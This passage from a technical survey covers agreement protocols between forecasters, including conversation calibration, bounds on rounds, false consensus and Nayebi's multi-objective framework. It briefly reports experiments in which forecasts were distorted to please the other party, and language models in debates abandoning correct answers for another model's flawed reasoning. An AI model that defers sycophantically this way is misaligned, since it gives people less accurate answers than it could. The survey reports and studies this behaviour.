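Conversation calibration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose a colleague hears the forecast each day from the weather forecaster in the first section and always replies 40%. He is calibrated, since it rained on 40% of all days. But it rained on only 10% of the days when he heard 10%, so he is not conversation-calibrated, and could become so only by using the forecasts he hears.

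Conversation calibration is still a much weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian's forecast has to be right on average given everything she knows, including the patient's file and every message so far. A conversation-calibrated forecaster only has to be right on average given her own forecast and the one she just heard. If each forecast can take ten values, there are 100 pairs to track in each round, whereas a conversation of ten messages can unfold in ten billion ways. The calibrated forecaster can also rely on a record of outcomes on similar occasions, instead of working out what the other party would have said in every possible state, as Bob did in the nine-state example.

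Nobody can keep these sums at exactly zero, and a partner might never make the same forecast twice. The full definition therefore groups the partner's forecasts into narrow ranges and allows a small distance to calibration within each range.

### Why disagreement cannot last

Suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the treatment will work for each of 100 patients. The doctor replies with 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half. If she is conversation-calibrated, the treatment works for 5 patients in the first group and 25 in the second.

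| Doctor's reply | Patients | Successes | Squared error of the model's 30% | Squared error of the doctor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 14.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 21 | 17 |

Each reply differs from the model's forecast by 0.2, and the squared error falls by 0.2², or 0.04, per patient. In general, if v is the average outcome in a group of days, replacing the forecast v′ with v lowers the average squared error by exactly (v − v′)².

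A conversation continues after a reply only if the reply differed from the previous forecast by at least ε. So if more than a fraction δ of all conversations continue past some round, the replies in that round lower the average squared error over all days by more than δε², where days that have already ended keep their final forecast. The average squared error starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there are fewer than 1/(δε²) such rounds. The parties therefore agree within about 1/(δε²) rounds on a fraction 1 − δ of the days.

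With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 1,000 rounds. As with Aaronson's bound, about a quarter of that is enough, because the doctor's first calibrated reply brings the average squared error to 1/4 or less. The arithmetic is also close to Aaronson's, but uses real outcomes in place of the prior.

The proof also shows that the forecasts become more accurate in every round that at least a fraction δ of the conversations continue past. In this example, 100 such rounds lower the average squared error by at least 0.1. The final forecasts are at least as accurate on average as the model's first forecast and the doctor's first reply, but they may be less accurate than the forecasts the two could make by pooling their information.

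### How many days it takes

Real agents have calibration errors, which change the bound to

1/(δε² − β),

where β measures the errors and shrinks as the number of days grows. The errors must be smaller than the progress made in each round, or the bound is worthless. Once β is down to half of δε², the bound is 2/(δε²), or 2,000 rounds in the example.

Reaching this agreement takes on the order of 1/(δ³ε⁶) days if both parties use a calibration method whose error grows like √T, such as the one by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues. With ε and δ at 0.1, that is a billion days, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires (24/(δε²))³ days, which is about 14 trillion for those values and about 700 million with ε and δ at 0.3. If each day represents one medical case, no hospital could treat close to a billion patients.

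These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. They are so large because the guarantee holds even against an adversary and because each party must be calibrated separately within thousands of narrow ranges in every round. Parties who face ordinary patients may need far fewer.

### Turning any model into a conversation partner

Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth show how to convert any predictive model into a conversation-calibrated one without opening it up or retraining it. The program works as follows:

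1. It opens each conversation with the original model's forecast.
2. For every later round, and every range in which the doctor's last forecast might fall, it keeps a separate copy of an online calibration algorithm.
3. When the doctor gives her forecast, the copy for that round and range supplies the reply.
4. At the end of the day, every copy that supplied a reply records the outcome.

Each copy stays calibrated whatever the outcomes are, so the whole program is conversation-calibrated with any partner, including a careless or hostile one. Each copy also needs little computation, because it only has to search a list of running errors.

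However, the copies never use the patient's data. After the opening forecast, the program's replies depend only on the round, the doctor's last number and the record of past outcomes. If she says 60% in round 2, the program's next reply is the same whether it opened with 20% or 80%. The model's information about this patient can therefore affect the conversation only through the opening forecast, and only if the doctor uses it.

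This causes a problem when both parties run the program, each with its own model. The second party's first reply comes straight from its own model and ignores the forecast it has just received. The final forecasts are therefore not guaranteed to be more accurate than either model's, although *Tractable Agreement Protocols* concludes that they will be. Suppose the first model predicts every outcome perfectly, the second always predicts 1/2, and half of all treatments work. In round 3 the first party's program receives the forecast 1/2. Its records show that about half of such treatments worked, so it outputs roughly 1/2 as well. The parties now agree, but the first party has replaced a perfect forecast with an uninformative one. The accuracy guarantee requires the second party to be conversation-calibrated from its first reply.

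*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, sets a stronger requirement for both parties. Within each group of days with the same pair of forecasts, each party's forecasts must be at least as accurate as those of any rule in a chosen class of rules that use that party's own data. This requirement implies conversation calibration as long as the class includes the rules that always give the same forecast.

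### Several quantities at once

The doctor and the model might forecast d quantities, such as the probabilities of ten different complications. The theorem only requires each party to be conversation-calibrated for each quantity separately, given the other's last forecast of that quantity. This requires much less than full calibration for whole lists of forecasts, which would need a number of groups exponential in d.

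The parties agree when their forecasts are close for every quantity. If the parties disagree, at least one forecast has moved by ε or more, which lowers the sum of squared errors by at least ε². This sum can be as large as d, so the bound becomes d/(δε²).

### Exchanging only recommended actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to state ten probabilities. In another version of the protocol, each party names only the action, such as a treatment or test, that looks best given its own forecasts. The doctor's utility is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the action and the outcomes. It must be linear in the outcomes, so that an action's average utility depends only on the average outcomes.

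The parties must now satisfy a form of decision calibration. For each pair of actions, the doctor's private forecast of each quantity must be right on average over the days when the model recommended the first action and the doctor then recommended the second. She never has to reveal her forecasts, and with five possible actions there are only 25 pairs to track in each round.

Suppose that on some days the doctor thinks her action beats the model's by more than ε. Her forecasts are right on average for that pair of actions, so her action is better by more than ε on average over those days. If this happens on more than a fraction δ of all days, the average utility rises by more than δε in that round. It can rise by at most 1 in total, so there can be at most about 1/(δε) such rounds.

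| What the parties exchange | Bound on rounds, given enough days | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of one quantity | 1/(δε²) | 1,000 |
| Forecasts of ten quantities | 10/(δε²) | 10,000 |
| Recommended actions, for any number of quantities | about 1/(δε) | about 100 |

The figures of 1,000 and 100 are not directly comparable, because ε is a difference between forecasts in one case and a loss of utility in the other. Two parties who put the chance of success at 55% and 95% might both recommend the treatment and stop at once. Bedaywi and colleagues construct problems in which the parties immediately agree on a poor action. If c bits of communication are enough to find the best action every time, the action they agree on may have a utility of only 2^(−c/2) on a scale with a maximum of 1, which is about 0.03 for c = 10.

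The number of days the parties need still grows with the number of quantities, d. It scales as d³ times the fifth power of the number of actions, divided by δ²ε². For ten quantities and five actions, this is about 30 billion days, ignoring constants.

There is also a gap in the proof. The argument above works if the conversation stops as soon as the latest speaker considers the other's last suggestion to be within ε of the best. But *Tractable Agreement Protocols* uses a stricter stopping rule, which also requires the previous speaker to accept the new suggestion, judging it by a forecast made before hearing it. Under that rule, conversations can last much longer than the bound allows. Suppose each party in turn uses a new piece of information to find an action that is better than the last one by 0.001. Without that information, the other party thought the action had an even chance of being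 worthless. It therefore rejects the suggestion based on its old forecast, and the conversation could continue this way for hundreds of rounds.

### More than two parties

With n parties, it is enough for one party to act as a hub. The hub must be conversation-calibrated with each of the others separately, and each of them needs to be conversation-calibrated only with the hub. Requiring everyone to be calibrated given the combination of everybody else's forecasts would be impractical, since the number of combinations grows exponentially with n. The program can be the hub, so the people have the easier task. The conversation ends when everyone is within ε/2 of the hub, which puts them all within ε of each other.

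Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth give a bound of 2n/(δε²) rounds, where one party speaks in each round. Their proof shows that the squared error falls once per cycle, in which all n parties speak, but then seems to count that fall once for every round in the cycle. If we count it only once per cycle, the same argument gives 4n(n − 1)/(δε²). For ten parties with ε and δ at 0.1, this raises the bound from 20,000 rounds to 360,000.

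### Recovering the theorem for a single conversation

A Bayesian with the correct prior is conversation-calibrated in the long run with any partner, as long as she knows how he chooses his messages. To prove this, suppose that right after Alice announces her expectation, someone redraws the day's outcome from her posterior distribution. This changes none of the probabilities, because the outcome already had that distribution given everything she knew. After the redraw, her forecast is by construction the true mean of the outcome, so her errors cancel out over many days.

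A result about a long series of conversations also gives one about a single conversation if Alice and Bob are Bayesians with the same correct prior. If they discussed a long series of independent cases drawn from that prior, their calibration errors would become negligible as the series grew, so most of their conversations would be short. They would learn nothing from one case that helps with the next, because the cases are independent and the prior is known. Their first conversation is therefore as likely to be short as any other, even if they never have the rest.

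This method gives agreement within 3/(δε²) messages with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is three times Aaronson's because the proof divides δ among three possible failures. For forecasts of d quantities, the same method gives a bound of 3d/(δε²).

Aaronson's coin example, in which the standard protocol needs nearly 1/ε² messages, also applies to conversation-calibrated agents in general, because it involves two Bayesians. It largely settles how the number of rounds depends on ε, although Nayebi, in a comparison of agreement frameworks, lists the lack of a lower bound among the limitations of this one.

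### What the guarantee requires

The parties can use this method only when they have a long run of cases with prompt feedback, such as forecasts of tomorrow's rain or next month's hospital readmissions. It would not work for Aaronson's question about sea levels in 2100, which has a single outcome that nobody will see for decades.

Feedback is a particular problem when the parties exchange actions. The theory assumes that the doctor's actions do not affect the outcomes and that both parties see every outcome. But a doctor who treats a patient never finds out what would have happened without the treatment.

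The doctor must also be conversation-calibrated, and no program enforces that. Suppose she says 90% every time, and the treatment works for 40% of patients. The model's replies will settle near 40%, and the two will never agree. Even so, apart from small errors, each of the model's replies is on average at least as accurate as the forecast it answers. But the doctor can undo the improvement with her next forecast.

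Whether people come close to meeting the condition is an empirical question. It is demanding, because a person must be calibrated separately in round 2, round 3 and so on, given each range of the model's forecasts. As *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out, agreement protocols also assume that both parties hold probabilistic beliefs and report them as numbers. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) avoids these assumptions by having a person and an AI system exchange sets of candidate answers along with ordinary text. It constrains only the AI system's sets and assumes nothing about how the person responds, so the person need not be calibrated.

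Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over days. With δ at 0.1, the parties may fail to agree quickly on one day in ten, and those days need not be random. If 5% of patients have a rare disease, the doctor and the model could disagree about all of them without violating the theorem. The forecasts they agree on are also right only on average, like those of any calibrated forecaster.

### Experiments with language models

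*Tractable Agreement Protocols* reports no experiments. Among the papers covered here, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) was the first to test conversation calibration, using AI models for both parties.

They begin with a theoretical example much like Aaronson's coins, in which each party knows some of the tosses and the right action depends on all of them. If the parties exchange exact probabilities, every message reveals one more toss, and they reach the answer they would have reached by pooling what they know. If they name only their preferred actions, every message repeats the first one, and in a version with three tosses they settle on the wrong action a quarter of the time. Parties who exchange actions agree faster partly because they share less information.

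The main experiments use mazes on a six-by-six grid. Each party sees half the cells, and together they see the whole maze. They take turns for four rounds, sending either a recommended next move or a probability for each move. A maze counts as solved if they get every move right.

In one set of experiments, Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks on the task, then distorted their forecasts by making them too confident and by pulling each one toward the other party's last forecast, as if the speaker were trying to please. With these distortions, performance got worse from round to round. A correction based only on the speaker's own forecast could not fully restore it. A correction that also used the other party's last forecast, as conversation calibration requires, recovered nearly all of the lost performance. This is the best evidence so far that the extra condition matters in practice.

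The other experiments used four OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Three of them did no better when asked to state probabilities than when they exchanged moves, and GPT-4.1-mini did only slightly better. Shi and colleagues then trained a small network on 100 mazes with known solutions to correct the stated probabilities. On 30 other mazes, the corrected probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds, compared with the uncorrected ones.

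The start is in the top left corner and the exit in the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time, which may explain much of this improvement. A crude rule replaced the model's forecast with an even split between down and right whenever the model favored up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, so it must have learned more than this pattern.

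Sending more information did not help. When each model received the other's full written response, the success rate was close to zero for both models tested this way, even though one of them, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve more than 85% of the mazes when given the whole grid. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports a similar problem in its survey of earlier work: language models in debates sometimes abandon correct answers for another model's flawed reasoning. A conversation-calibrated agent could make that mistake in a single case, but its replies must be at least as accurate on average as the forecasts it received.

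These experiments suggest that a useful correction can be made with far less data than the proof requires, at least when all the cases are of the same kind. They do not test the theorem's main claim, because every conversation had four rounds and nobody measured how long agreement took. No doctor, or any other person, has been tested as the second party.

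## When agreement makes beliefs more accurate

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* showed that conversation between calibrated forecasters does not raise their average squared error, but it can still leave them far less accurate than they could be. In the two-coin example of a false consensus, Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip and estimate the probability that the two results differ. Both say 1/2, so they agree immediately, even though the two results together determine the answer.

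The agents in the nine-state example avoided a false consensus, because the 1/3 they settled on is also the answer they would have given after pooling their information. Several research groups have looked for conditions that guarantee this.

### Evidence that overlaps

Another example, for comparison with the coins, uses a different kind of evidence. A statement is equally likely to be true or false, and Alice and Bob each have a test of it that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows how much learning Alice's evidence reduces a person's average squared error.

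| | Listener with no evidence | Bob, who has his own evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two tests | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Alice's test is worth less to Bob than to an outsider, because his own test has already given him some of the same information. Economists call such pieces of evidence substitutes. Her coin is worth nothing to an outsider, but Bob can combine it with his own to answer the question with certainty, so the coins are complements.

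Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, turn this into a condition called rectangle substitutes. At any point in a conversation, the messages so far have narrowed Alice's possible observations to some set S and Bob's to some set T. The condition is that for every choice of S and T,

value of Alice's observation to somebody who knows Bob's ≤ its value to somebody who knows only S and T,

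where value means the reduction in expected squared error. If this holds, any conversation that brings the agents close to agreement also brings them close to the estimate they would reach by pooling everything. It doesn't matter what kind of messages they exchange.

Agreement here means a small average gap between Alice's and Bob's numbers over all the states, so matching on one occasion is not enough. If both tests come out positive, Alice and Bob both start at 80%, but the tests could easily have differed, which would have put one of them at 80% and the other at 20%. Once they both announce 80%, each can infer that the other's test was also positive, and both move to 94%.

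The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the agents' estimates are nearly always very close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob can usually guess which interval Alice's estimate is in, and telling him would hardly change his estimate. Once he knows the interval, the substitutes condition implies that the rest of Alice's evidence would improve his estimate no more than it would improve the estimate of an outsider who knows only the interval. That outsider already knows Alice's estimate to within the width of the interval, so the rest of her evidence would help very little. Shorter intervals make this step more precise but also make the two estimates more likely to fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

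The best compromise gives a rather weak bound. If the average squared gap between the agents is 4ε, each agent's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). To guarantee a typical distance of at most 0.1 from the pooled estimate, the typical gap between the agents can be at most about 0.00006. With Aaronson's two-bit messages, the proof's upper limit for reaching that gap is a trillion messages.

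Agents who satisfy the condition and come close to agreement also stay fairly close, so the sudden large disagreements that Aaronson described cannot happen. If the condition fails by at most δ on average, the bound on the squared error rises by only δ. For the two coins, δ is 1/4, which equals the squared error of always saying 1/2.

Frongillo and colleagues also extend the theorem to other measures of error. If Alice puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and Bob at one in ten billion, the squared difference is only 0.0001, but most people would say they disagree strongly. Their disagreement is large when measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is based on ratios of probabilities. Agreement by this measure also implies accuracy if the evidence satisfies the substitutes condition for the same measure.

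### Independent errors

In *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) obtain a better bound under a narrower condition. They require the agents' evidence to be independent once the outcome is fixed, as it is for two tests with unrelated errors. They measure evidence in bits, with one bit being the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. The two tests provide 0.28 bits each and 0.46 bits together, whereas the two coins provide no information separately but a full bit together.

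When evidence is independent in this sense, all the agents' evidence together is worth at most the sum of what each agent's evidence is worth alone. This remains true during a conversation, because each message depends only on the speaker's evidence and on what everybody has already heard. So if n agents talk until nobody's private evidence is worth more than ε further bits, all of their private evidence together is worth at most nε further bits. For example, if each of ten agents has evidence worth at most 0.01 further bits, the group has left at most 0.1 bits unused.

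Real experts often violate this condition. For example, two doctors who rely on the same faulty laboratory will make the same mistakes. But shared sources do not always cause a false consensus. If Alice and Bob have read exactly the same report, their evidence is not independent given the outcome, but it still satisfies rectangle substitutes because neither can learn anything from the other.

The type of evidence also affects when people want to share it. Suppose a prediction market pays each trader according to how much her announcement improves the public forecast. Kong and Schoenebeck show that under a logarithmic scoring rule, her expected payment equals the number of bits she reveals. Alice would earn 0.28 for revealing her test result before Bob reveals his, but only 0.18 afterward, so she should speak immediately. With the coins she should wait, because she would earn nothing by going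 first and 1 by going second.

When the agents' information is complementary, the order in which they speak can also determine what they agree on. *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements* (Kong, 2023) uses this to model pictures that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The example below has six equally likely states. Alice knows the row, Bob knows the column, and both are estimating the number in the cell.

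| | Bob sees A | Bob sees B | Bob sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sees 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alice sees 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Suppose the true state is the top left cell. If Alice speaks first, she says 2/3, which reveals her row, and Bob then knows that the answer is 0. If Bob speaks first, he says 1/2, which rules out column C. Both rows now average 1/2, so Alice says 1/2 whichever row she sees. Her estimate no longer reveals her row, and both of them stay at 1/2. This cannot happen when the signals are substitutes, because every speaking order then leads to the pooled estimate.

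### A learning condition in place of a prior

These theorems are about perfect Bayesians who share a known prior. *Collaborative Prediction*, by Collina and colleagues, returns to parties who may have no prior but who talk every day and then see the outcome. The goal is also weaker than full pooling, since the final forecasts only have to be as accurate as the best rule in some chosen class that uses both parties' data, such as linear formulas.

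As the previous section described, within each group of days with the same pair of forecasts, each party's forecasts must be at least as accurate as any rule in a class based on its own data. We now add a weak learning condition that connects the two parties' classes to the joint one. If some joint rule beats the best constant forecast on any collection of days, a rule that uses only Alice's data or only Bob's must also beat it on those days, though perhaps by much less.

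The leaking roof shows why this is enough. Suppose Alice and Bob have settled on $20,000 every time. With costs in thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 50, and a joint rule that used both the tiles and the timbers would reduce it to zero. The weak learning condition implies that one of them can improve on $20,000 on their own. Alice could reduce the error to 25 by taking the tiles into account, so by settling on $20,000 she has failed to meet her own requirement. So if both parties meet their requirements and agree on nearly all days, no joint rule can do much better than they do.

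Linear formulas always satisfy the weak learning condition. A joint linear formula is the sum of a part that uses Alice's data and a part that uses Bob's, so if the sum tracks the outcome, at least one part must too. But if the joint formula beats a constant prediction by γ, the guaranteed advantage for a single party is only of order γ², so an advantage of 0.1 may shrink to about 0.01. The parties need enough data to detect this smaller advantage.

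This condition covers some cases in which the evidence is complementary. Suppose Alice and Bob want to know how much the contents of a box weigh. Bob has weighed the full box, and Alice knows what the box weighs empty, which tells her nothing about the contents. Her opening estimate is the same every day and his is rough, so no formula could get the right answer from those two numbers. But once Bob states his estimate, Alice can work out the full weight and subtract the weight of the empty box. Collina and colleagues prove that conversation is sometimes necessary in this way, even when each party's best forecast and the best joint forecast are linear.

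The guarantee is weak when the class of rules is too limited. For example, the best linear formula for whether two coins differ is the constant 1/2, so a false consensus on 1/2 satisfies the theorem. A class that includes the rule "the coins differ" would fail the weak learning condition, because neither party's coin alone helps predict the answer. Collina and colleagues also prove that whenever the condition fails, there are situations in which both parties meet their requirements but some joint rule does better than they do.

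The result also applies to a single conversation between Bayesians who share a correct prior. After enough messages, their estimate is about as accurate on average as the best linear formula that uses both agents' data and has coefficients of limited size. This holds for every prior, unlike earlier theorems about agreement and accuracy.

### Agreeing on the best action

Agents who have to choose an action can face a larger version of the coin problem. Bedaywi and colleagues give each of two agents a random whole number from 0 to 31 and ask for the remainder when the sum is divided by 32. A correct answer earns a reward, which is very slightly higher when the answer is 0. Each agent considers all 32 answers equally likely, so both propose 0 for the higher reward. They will propose 0 forever and be right one time in 32, although they could always be right if they told each other their numbers,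 which takes ten bits. The two-coin example is the same problem with only the numbers 0 and 1.

Examples like this one give the earlier figure of 2^(−c/2) for problems in which c bits are enough for perfect play. The fraction falls exponentially because each extra bit of private information multiplies the number of possible answers, while the agents keep proposing the same one. Larger groups can do even worse. When three agents must give the remainders for the first and second numbers and for the second and third, 15 bits are enough for perfect play, but agents that agree succeed only once in 1,024 times.

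Two agents also cannot do much worse than this if rewards are never negative and the agreement is lasting, meaning that further proposals would not change it. A perfect c-bit conversation sorts the pairs of observations into at most 2ᶜ rectangles and assigns one action to each. Under lasting agreement, each agent rates the agreed action at least as highly as any other, whatever that agent has observed. So the action assigned to a rectangle cannot earn more there than the agreed action earns over all the states compatible with Alice's side of the rectangle, and likewise for Bob's side. Summing over all the rectangles and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the agreed action earns at least 2^(−c/2) of the optimum.

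Another of their examples shows why lasting agreement can take so long to reach. Alice and Bob each receive a number from 1 to 1,000,000. The two numbers are either equal or adjacent, and the agents have to say which. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each adjacent pair, so an agent with 1 or 1,000,000 thinks the numbers are probably equal, and an agent with any other number thinks they are probably different. If both say "different", they rule out only 1 and 1,000,000, and the next round rules out only 2 and 999,999. On average this continues for about 250,000 rounds. Yet two bits would be enough, because each agent could say whether their number is odd or even.

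Bedaywi and colleagues propose an alternative they call coarsening, the method mentioned earlier in which an algorithm picks yes-or-no questions for the agents to answer. The algorithm looks for a set of Alice's observations, a set of Bob's and an action for which the answers to the current questions give a wrong estimate of the average reward. It then adds questions about whether the agents' observations belong to those sets. As in Aaronson's proof, each addition raises an average of squares that has an upper limit, so about 1/ε² questions are enough to keep every such error below ε.

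The agents then take the action with the highest average reward given their answers. Within each group of states with the same answers, the algorithm uses the true average reward, so the plan earns exactly what the algorithm predicts. A less careful approximation might look accurate for short conversations but fail for the longer one where the agents answer every question.

To come within δ of the best reward that c bits can achieve with m actions, the agents need on the order of

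2ᶜ × min(m, 2ᶜ)/δ²

bits. This does not depend on the number of possible observations. The conditions behind the two accuracy theorems above imply that a limited number of bits is enough, so coarsening needs weaker assumptions than they do. However, Collina and colleagues can handle data with far too many possible values to list, while the coarsening algorithm has to go through every pair of observations.

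That requirement makes the bound less impressive in practice. With c = 2, m = 2 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 800 bits, ignoring constants. In the example with a million numbers, Alice and Bob could reveal everything to each other in 40 bits. The bound is lower than the number of bits needed for full disclosure only if each agent has more than about 2⁴⁰⁰ possible observations, too many for any algorithm to go through one by one. The algorithm may need far fewer questions than the bound allows, but Bedaywi and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

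### Combining two forecasts with a fixed rule

We could collect one forecast from each of two forecasters and combine them with a formula, instead of letting them talk. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this can go wrong even if both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Suppose a hospital averages two forecasts of each patient's chance of recovery and predicts recovery only if the average is above 50%. Here are 16 patients.

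| Patients | Recovered | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 25% | 80% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 100% | 62.5% |
| 12 | 12 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

Another 16 patients are the same except that Alice's and Bob's forecasts are swapped. Both forecasters are calibrated over all 32 patients. Alice, for example, says 25% for four patients, one of whom recovers, and 80% for fifteen, twelve of whom recover. If the hospital followed either forecaster alone, it would make four mistakes. The average of their forecasts is always above 50%, so the hospital predicts recovery for everybody and makes six mistakes.

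Other simple rules have the same weakness. Following the more confident forecaster, for example, gives exactly the same predictions here. Peng and colleagues prove that a fixed rule that never does worse than the less accurate forecaster must essentially always follow the same forecaster. To prove this, they take a pair of forecasts for which the rule overrules someone, construct a situation where the rule is wrong in those cases, and add other cases to keep every forecaster calibrated. If the rule overrules each forecaster at some point, they can mix these situations into one where it does worse than every forecaster.

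The one exception is when a calibrated forecaster says 0% or 100%. She is then always right, so a rule can safely defer to her. A rule can't safely defer to a forecast of 95%, because a calibrated forecast may still be badly wrong in the cases where the other forecaster disagrees. In the table, 80% of patients recover when Bob says 80%, but none of those patients recover when Alice says 25%.

The theorem is about the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions. Under squared error, averaging is never worse than the less accurate forecaster. In this example, averaging even lowers the average squared error from 0.098 to 0.068, although it increases the number of wrong predictions. Collina and colleagues write that their conversations avoid the theorem because the parties interact, but the theorem does not apply to their main guarantee because that guarantee is about squared error.

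A hospital could do better if it knew that the forecasters' errors were independent, or if it kept records of both forecasts together with the outcomes. In this example, a rule fitted to those records would make no mistakes. Conversation calibration requires the parties to learn from the same kind of record. But a rule fitted to such records can only use information that the forecasts contain. If Alice and Bob forecast whether their coins differ, both forecasts are always 50%, so no rule for combining them can do better than guessing.

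## Nayebi: agreement on many objectives without a shared prior

Most of the Bayesian results so far assume that the agents share a prior and discuss a single quantity. Nayebi drops both assumptions in a framework called ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, in which N agents with different priors try to agree on M quantities. He designed it to model people and AI systems trying to agree on objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. His main results are bounds on how much communication and computation agreement takes. However, his theorem that the agents always reach agreement needs an extra assumption, and a 2025 proof of his general lower bound counts the same bits many times.

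### The framework

Each objective, or task, has its own list of D possible states and a function f that gives every state a score between 0 and 1. If the objective is honesty, a state might be a user's request together with an AI system's reply, and the score might measure how honest the reply is. All the agents use the same function. Their estimates of the score differ because they have different information and different priors about which state is true.

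Everybody knows everybody's knowledge partitions. The agents broadcast messages, usually their current expectations of f, and update on them as in the standard protocol. They ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agree if, for every task and every pair of agents,

Pr(|Alice's expectation of f − Bob's expectation of f| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Each expectation is based on the agent's own prior and everything she has learned. With one task and a common prior, this is Aaronson's (ε, δ)-agreement, and the probability comes from the common prior. Nayebi does not specify whose prior it comes from when the priors differ.

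The framework measures how far apart two priors are with a quantity that the game theorist Ziv Hellman introduced in 2013. The prior distance ν is the smallest total change in probabilities that would give both agents the same prior. If each agent has a single prior, this is

ν = sum over all states of |Alice's probability − Bob's probability|.

Suppose Alice gives two states probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Bob gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then ν is 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6. With a common prior, ν is 0, and its maximum is 2.

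Prior distance limits how much agents can knowingly disagree. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's estimates are common knowledge, and that the set in Aumann's proof contains every state. By the averaging step in that proof, each agent's estimate must equal that agent's expectation before seeing any evidence. For a quantity between 0 and 1, these expectations can differ by at most ν/2. The estimates are therefore equal when ν is 0, but can differ by up to 0.8 when ν is 1.6.

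### When different opinions fit one prior

Nayebi's algorithm relies on an idea that Hellman and Dov Samet developed in 2012. Agents who started with different priors may now hold opinions that a common prior could also have produced. If so, they can carry on as if they had all started with that prior.

For example, let Alice's cells be {1,2} and {3}, and Bob's {1} and {2,3}. Alice considers state 1 three times as likely as state 2, and Bob considers state 3 twice as likely as state 2. A shared prior of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 on the three states gives both ratios. Such a prior exists for any two ratios, as long as each agent gives every state in a cell a positive probability within that cell. This is because Alice's ratio relates states 1 and 2, Bob's relates states 2 and 3, and there is no third ratio that could conflict with them.

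If both agents instead had the single cell {1,2,3}, each would have an opinion about every ratio, and a common prior would have to match both sets of opinions.

Partitions are connected if a chain of such links joins every pair of states, with each link coming from a different agent than the one before. They are tight if there is only one such chain for each pair. We can check whether connected partitions are tight by counting the agents' cells, which must add up to (N − 1)D + 1. In the example this is 3 + 1 = 4, the number of cells Alice and Bob have in total. The canonical equalities require the common prior's ratios to match the agents' ratios within each cell. When the partitions are connected and tight, some prior always satisfies these equalities.

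### The two-stage algorithm

Nayebi's algorithm handles the tasks one at a time. In the first stage, the agents take turns announcing their expectations. After each round, they check whether any common prior fits all their current opinions, and they continue until one does. In the second stage, they adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's protocol for groups until they agree.

The theorem states that the agents ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agree after at most

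O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²))

messages. Here δ is the total probability of failure over all the tasks.

The first term is the number of messages needed to find common priors. Messages can split an agent's partition at most D − 1 times, so N agents have fewer than ND splits in total. Nayebi argues that as long as the agents disagree, every O(N) messages cause at least one split. Multiplying the number of splits by the number of messages per split gives N²D messages for each task.

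The second term comes from Aaronson's bound for N agents in a network of diameter d, which Nayebi writes as Nd²/(δε)². In the worst case the agents form a ring, so d is proportional to N and the bound becomes N³/(δε)². Dividing δ by N², so that all pairs agree at once, multiplies this by N⁴. Dividing δ by M, so that the agents succeed on every task, multiplies it by M², and adding up the M tasks multiplies it by M again.

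These exponents are higher than necessary. Aaronson's bound contains δ rather than δ², so the same steps would give M²N⁵/(δε²). Nayebi also proves that his bound stays the same if the agents use two-bit messages like Aaronson's "high", "medium" and "low".

### Agents who have nothing to tell each other

The first stage can go on forever. Suppose there are two states, and f is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Neither Alice nor Bob has any private information, so each has a single cell containing both states. Alice's prior gives the first state probability 0.9, and Bob's gives it 0.1.

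Alice announces 0.9. She would have said this in either state, so Bob can't rule anything out. Alice learns nothing from Bob's 0.1 for the same reason. Their partitions never split, and no common prior fits both opinions, because Alice considers the first state nine times as likely as the second while Bob considers it one ninth as likely. Their estimates stay 0.8 apart however long they talk, so the theorem is false as stated.

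The mistake is in the published conference paper's argument that disagreement leads to a split. Nayebi reasons that if two agents disagree, at least one will soon receive a "surprising" message and rule out some states. This is correct for agents with a common prior, as the 1982 proof for the standard protocol showed. With different priors, Bob may find Alice's 0.9 unreasonable without learning anything about which state is true. If he did not know her prior, her announcement would tell him something about it, but that is not evidence about the state.

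Private information does not necessarily solve this problem. Suppose Alice sees one coin flip, Bob sees another, and each estimates the probability that the coins match. Both think that each coin is fair, but Alice believes the coins are linked so that they match 90% of the time, and Bob believes they match 10% of the time. Alice announces 0.9 whether she sees heads or tails, and Bob always announces 0.1. Neither learns anything, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw.

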